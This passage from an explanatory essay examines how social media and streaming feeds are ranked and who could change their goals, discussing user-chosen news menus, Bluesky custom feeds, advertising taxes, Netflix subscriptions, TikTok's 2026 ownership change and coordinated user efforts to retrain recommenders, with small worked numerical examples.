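People may be unhappy with their feeds even if they rarely use the controls. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) ran a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users and compared the news pages each person followed with the mix that person said they wanted. On average, the pages they followed were more partisan and less reliable than that mix. Participants said they had found most of these pages through suggestions from friends and from Facebook, and had seldom searched for them.

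Some participants then saw a menu of popular news outlets and could follow or unfollow each with one click. Among those who got the menu and no new information, 71% followed or unfollowed at least one page. Learning how reliable various outlets were, without getting the menu, had no detectable effect on which pages another group followed.

The menu made the average selection less partisan and brought it closer to what people had said they wanted. Selections became more reliable in the group that got both the menu and information about reliability. The changes remained four weeks later, when participants also reported more trust in the news they saw on Facebook. To check that people weren't just trying to please the researchers, Braghieri and colleagues had one group withdraw the researchers' access to their list of pages before choosing. That group made similar changes.

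This is good evidence that many people would choose somewhat better news than they get. But the evidence comes from a menu that researchers drew up, and Facebook has no obvious commercial reason to offer one. The menu also doesn't change the value function. Pages that people follow supply about 41% of the news in their Facebook feeds, according to earlier research that Braghieri and colleagues cite, and Facebook still decides which of those posts go to the top.

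In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, the feed that 20 young adults built for an invented person also had sources with better reliability ratings than those in a feed designed to maximise engagement. However, people may be more high-minded when they choose for someone else, and the researchers had excluded four people whose behaviour already matched their stated preferences.

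### Feeds from outside the company

A more ambitious proposal, known as middleware, would let users replace the company's ranking with one they choose from independent providers. A civil rights group, a news organisation or a doctor could each offer a ranking with its own goal.

Bluesky has offered custom feeds on a large scale since 2023. When a user opens one, a request goes to a separate server that runs the feed. According to AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, this server replies with a list of post addresses, and the user's own server then fetches and displays the posts. Most people who build feeds use a third-party tool such as SkyFeed, which hosts the feed for them. Within the tool's limits, the builder decides which posts appear and in what order, whereas Facebook and X make that decision themselves.

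Most of these feeds have almost no audience. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected data on 88,302 custom feeds made by 41,955 people. Bluesky doesn't reveal who subscribes to a feed, so they counted the users who had liked it. About 39,000 feeds had no likes, the median among the rest was three, and only 121 had more than 1,000. In 2024, only 139,000 of Bluesky's roughly 5 million users had liked any feed (*Bluesky*, 2024).

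Some of the 24 feed creators whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed blame Bluesky for this. A platform can influence which ranking people use even if it lets anyone write one. The creators say new users don't know custom feeds exist, and one complained that the page for finding feeds had shown the same top feeds for two years. Bluesky's own Discover feed also learns from clicks and views that outsiders mostly can't see, although the company has begun to share such data.

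Hobbyists do most of the work on these feeds, and many cover the costs themselves. One creator runs a popular feed of vetted news organisations in which about 2% of posts are advertisements. The feed earned an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 in a year, and the creator gave about half of that away. SkyFeed, which is free to use and hosts more feeds than any other tool, has struggled to cover its costs.

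But running a feed can be cheap. *Serving the For You feed*, by Spacecowboy, describes a personalised feed that about 72,000 people load every day on Bluesky, where roughly a million people a day like something. It runs on a gaming computer in its builder's living room and costs about $30 a month, or 0.04 cents per user. That figure excludes the builder's time and the cost of storing and displaying the posts, which Bluesky mainly pays. Spacecowboy estimates that the same computer could serve all of Bluesky's active users if it switched to a simpler calculation.

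Privacy is harder to solve. Likes on Bluesky are public, but the hobbyist who built the For You feed also keeps a log of which posts it has shown to people and how they responded. The log helps improve the ranking, but it is also a record of what tens of thousands of people have been reading. Every additional provider needs similar data to compete with the platform, so each one adds another place where the data could leak.

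### What Bluesky's users picked

By September 2026, For You had become the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. It finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else those people have liked recently. Even when people could choose a feed with any goal, their most popular choice still ranked posts by engagement, though it has no advertisements and its builder refuses donations.

The builder's goal does affect how changes to the feed are judged. Spacecowboy judges them by how often people press "show more" and "show less", which is closer to considered judgement than time spent. In one test lasting over a month, a change to the feed raised "show more" presses by 5.7% and cut "show less" presses by 5.2%. A commercial platform could run the same test, but it would also have to check the effect on its advertising.

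Some people choose feeds for their quality. Three of the creators interviewed had feeds with more than 10,000 likes, and two of those three run feeds of carefully selected news. This suggests that middleware is useful for people who already know they want something better, but it doesn't show how many such people there are.

Middleware also does little for third parties. A partisan can pick a feed full of attacks on the other side, and the people being attacked have no say in that choice. A provider that wanted to protect them could use bridging, but it would have to attract users who prefer a bridging feed to their current one.

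Large platforms would also have to give outsiders access to the posts they rank, and they have little reason to. Researchers' browser extensions can only work with the posts a platform has already chosen to send. If the platform doesn't send an explainer on a disputed bill, an extension can't move it up the feed.

### Taxing digital advertising

A tax on digital advertising is meant to make businesses that depend on attention less profitable. The economist Paul Romer proposed one in 2019, partly to push platforms towards subscriptions, and Maryland passed one in 2021. On its own, a flat tax gives a company no reason to change its ranking. If an engagement-optimised feed earns more than a higher-quality one before a 50% tax, it still earns more afterwards.

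The tax can matter if the company has another way to make money. Take again the moreish feed, with six posts a session, and the better feed, with two. Suppose the company could charge a fee of 4 for the better feed, and each post earns 1.5 in advertising, in the same units.

| Tax on advertising | Company keeps from the moreish feed | Company keeps from the better feed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
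| One third | 6 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| One half | 4.5 | 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 |

If the tax is above one third, the company earns more from the better feed. But the moreish feed was worth 9 to the company and the user together before tax, and the better feed is worth only 7. The tax therefore does good overall only if the moreish feed harms other people by more than 2 a session. The example assumes that the company can charge users the full value of the feed.

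A tax also makes quality cheaper for an owner who already values it. For a company of Meta's size, putting the explainer above the jab would cost about $101 million a quarter in lost sales. With a 50% tax, the company would bear only half that cost, so an owner willing to give up $63 million could afford it. An owner who limits the percentage of sessions lost would behave as before. The tax on likes and shares that Germano and colleagues suggest is more direct, because it changes which posts are profitable even when nobody subscribes.

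### Subscription services also count viewing

A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns the same whether a subscriber watches for one hour or thirty, so in theory it cares only about whether people renew. But it still has to predict renewals, and how much people watch is the obvious sign.

Netflix, the best-documented case, earns most of its money from subscriptions, though it also sells a cheaper plan with advertisements. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) treat total engagement and the variety of what people watch as strong proxies for the value of recommendations to the firm, because both are associated with satisfaction and retention. Using a model fitted to data from two million users, they estimate that recommending only the most popular titles would cut engagement by 12%, and that returning to the type of algorithm Netflix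 used about ten years earlier would cut it by 4%.

Netflix also tests its progress with a holdout. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. The improvements released in that time raised total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles.

These results support the objection that removing advertising doesn't remove a platform's interest in engagement, but they don't show that Netflix maximises engagement. Aridor and colleagues say that the measures in their study are not the core metrics the company optimises for. More viewing may also mean that people found something they wanted, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about what recommendations are worth to users.

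Netflix is weak evidence about how subscriptions affect discussion, because its viewers don't talk to each other on the service. A social network that charged for access would also lose many of the people who make it worth joining. Meta's advertising brings in about $5.80 a month per daily user. If only one in ten of those users subscribed, each would have to pay about $58 a month to replace that revenue.

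### Public and non-profit owners

A public broadcaster or a charity has no shareholders asking for more advertising revenue. But Stray reported in 2021 that engagement dominated recommendations even at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC. He argues that this happens under any business model, because a system with no engagement has no users. Public bodies are probably also under pressure to show that people want what they offer.

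Platforms could still give other goals more weight. Stray cites one news organisation that used its recommender system to increase the diversity of what its audience read. This example shows that other goals are possible, but a news site chooses from its own articles, whereas a social network has to rank whatever its users write. Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, largely avoids the problem because, as Zhou and colleagues note, it limits feed curation to personal filters and each server's policies.

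### TikTok's new American owners

In January 2026, TikTok's American business partly changed hands. US law had required its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or face a ban. A new joint venture now has mostly American investors, with ByteDance as the largest single shareholder at 19.9%, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). The change looks like a natural test of whether owners determine a ranking's goal.

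The TikTok deal is a weak test of whether new owners can change the goal, because it left the business that profits from attention largely where it was. Fortune (2026) reports that the joint venture handles data security and moderation, reviews the code and retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data. But TikTok's existing US entities keep the advertising, marketing and e-commerce. One of them, which took on some of TikTok's American staff, remains under ByteDance's ownership, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)*.

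Retraining also leaves the goal unchanged, because it only changes the model's predictions, such as how likely an American is to watch a video to the end. Unless someone also changes the weights in the value function, the feed will be ranked for the same goal using different data. Oracle, the software company that hosts the algorithm, owns 15% of the venture. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* argues that Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't independently change how it works, or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property.

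Outsiders know very little about how TikTok has ranked posts since then. Within days of the deal, users claimed that TikTok was suppressing political posts. The Deep Dive reports that the venture blamed an outage that made some creators see zero views. Four months later, Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that the venture had released little further information, such as a timetable, about the retraining or the code review. No published audit appears to compare the American feed before and after the change. Outsiders can read the privacy policy, which *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) scored lower on transparency and user protection in 2026 than in 2024, but the policy does not state what the feed is designed to maximise.

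X is a better test, because Elon Musk bought the whole company. The reported boost to his own posts suggests that a new owner can change a ranking quickly, but buyers have their own aims, which may not include better discussion.

### Users who train the algorithm together

Users can also try to change a ranking by changing what it learns. Some already do this, for example by liking books by authors they think the algorithm suppresses, so that other people will see those books. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds.

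This can work because recommendation systems predict one person's tastes from other people's. They find patterns in a huge table of users and items, and leave out patterns too weak to be worth learning. A small invented example shows the effect of a protest. Each number measures how much a user engages with a book.

| | Popular book | Niche book |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 |
| Cal | 1 | 0 (0.9 during the protest) |
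| Dee | 0 | 1 |

The table contains two patterns, with strengths (singular values) of 1.73 for the popular book and 1 for the niche one. If the system drops every pattern weaker than 1.1, it learns nothing about Dee's taste and shows her the popular book. When Cal pretends to like the niche book at 0.9, the strengths rise to 1.87 and 1.15. The system then keeps both patterns and shows Dee the book she wants, while the other three users still see the popular one.

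Cal has to judge the size of the boost fairly well. A boost below about 0.7 achieves nothing, and one above 1 would make the system start showing Cal the niche book as well. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, a group can improve recommendations for some users without making them worse for anyone. The main condition is that the minority's tastes differ enough from the majority's. They also simulated a protest with real data from the book site Goodreads, in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books joined in, a share few real protests could recruit. Recommendations improved significantly for the niche readers the protest was meant to help, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

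The protest also benefits the platform. Total engagement in the example rises from 4 to 4.9 because Cal now interacts with a book Cal doesn't care about. Fedorova and colleagues prove that an effective protest of this kind benefits any company that wants to maximise engagement. The users have improved the system's information without changing the company's goal.

The method works just as well for people with worse aims, such as a group that wants to spread a rumour. Cunningham and colleagues report that some platforms already limit the influence of users who report or block posts strategically. To pressure the company to change its goal, protesters would have to reduce their engagement by using the platform less or leaving it.
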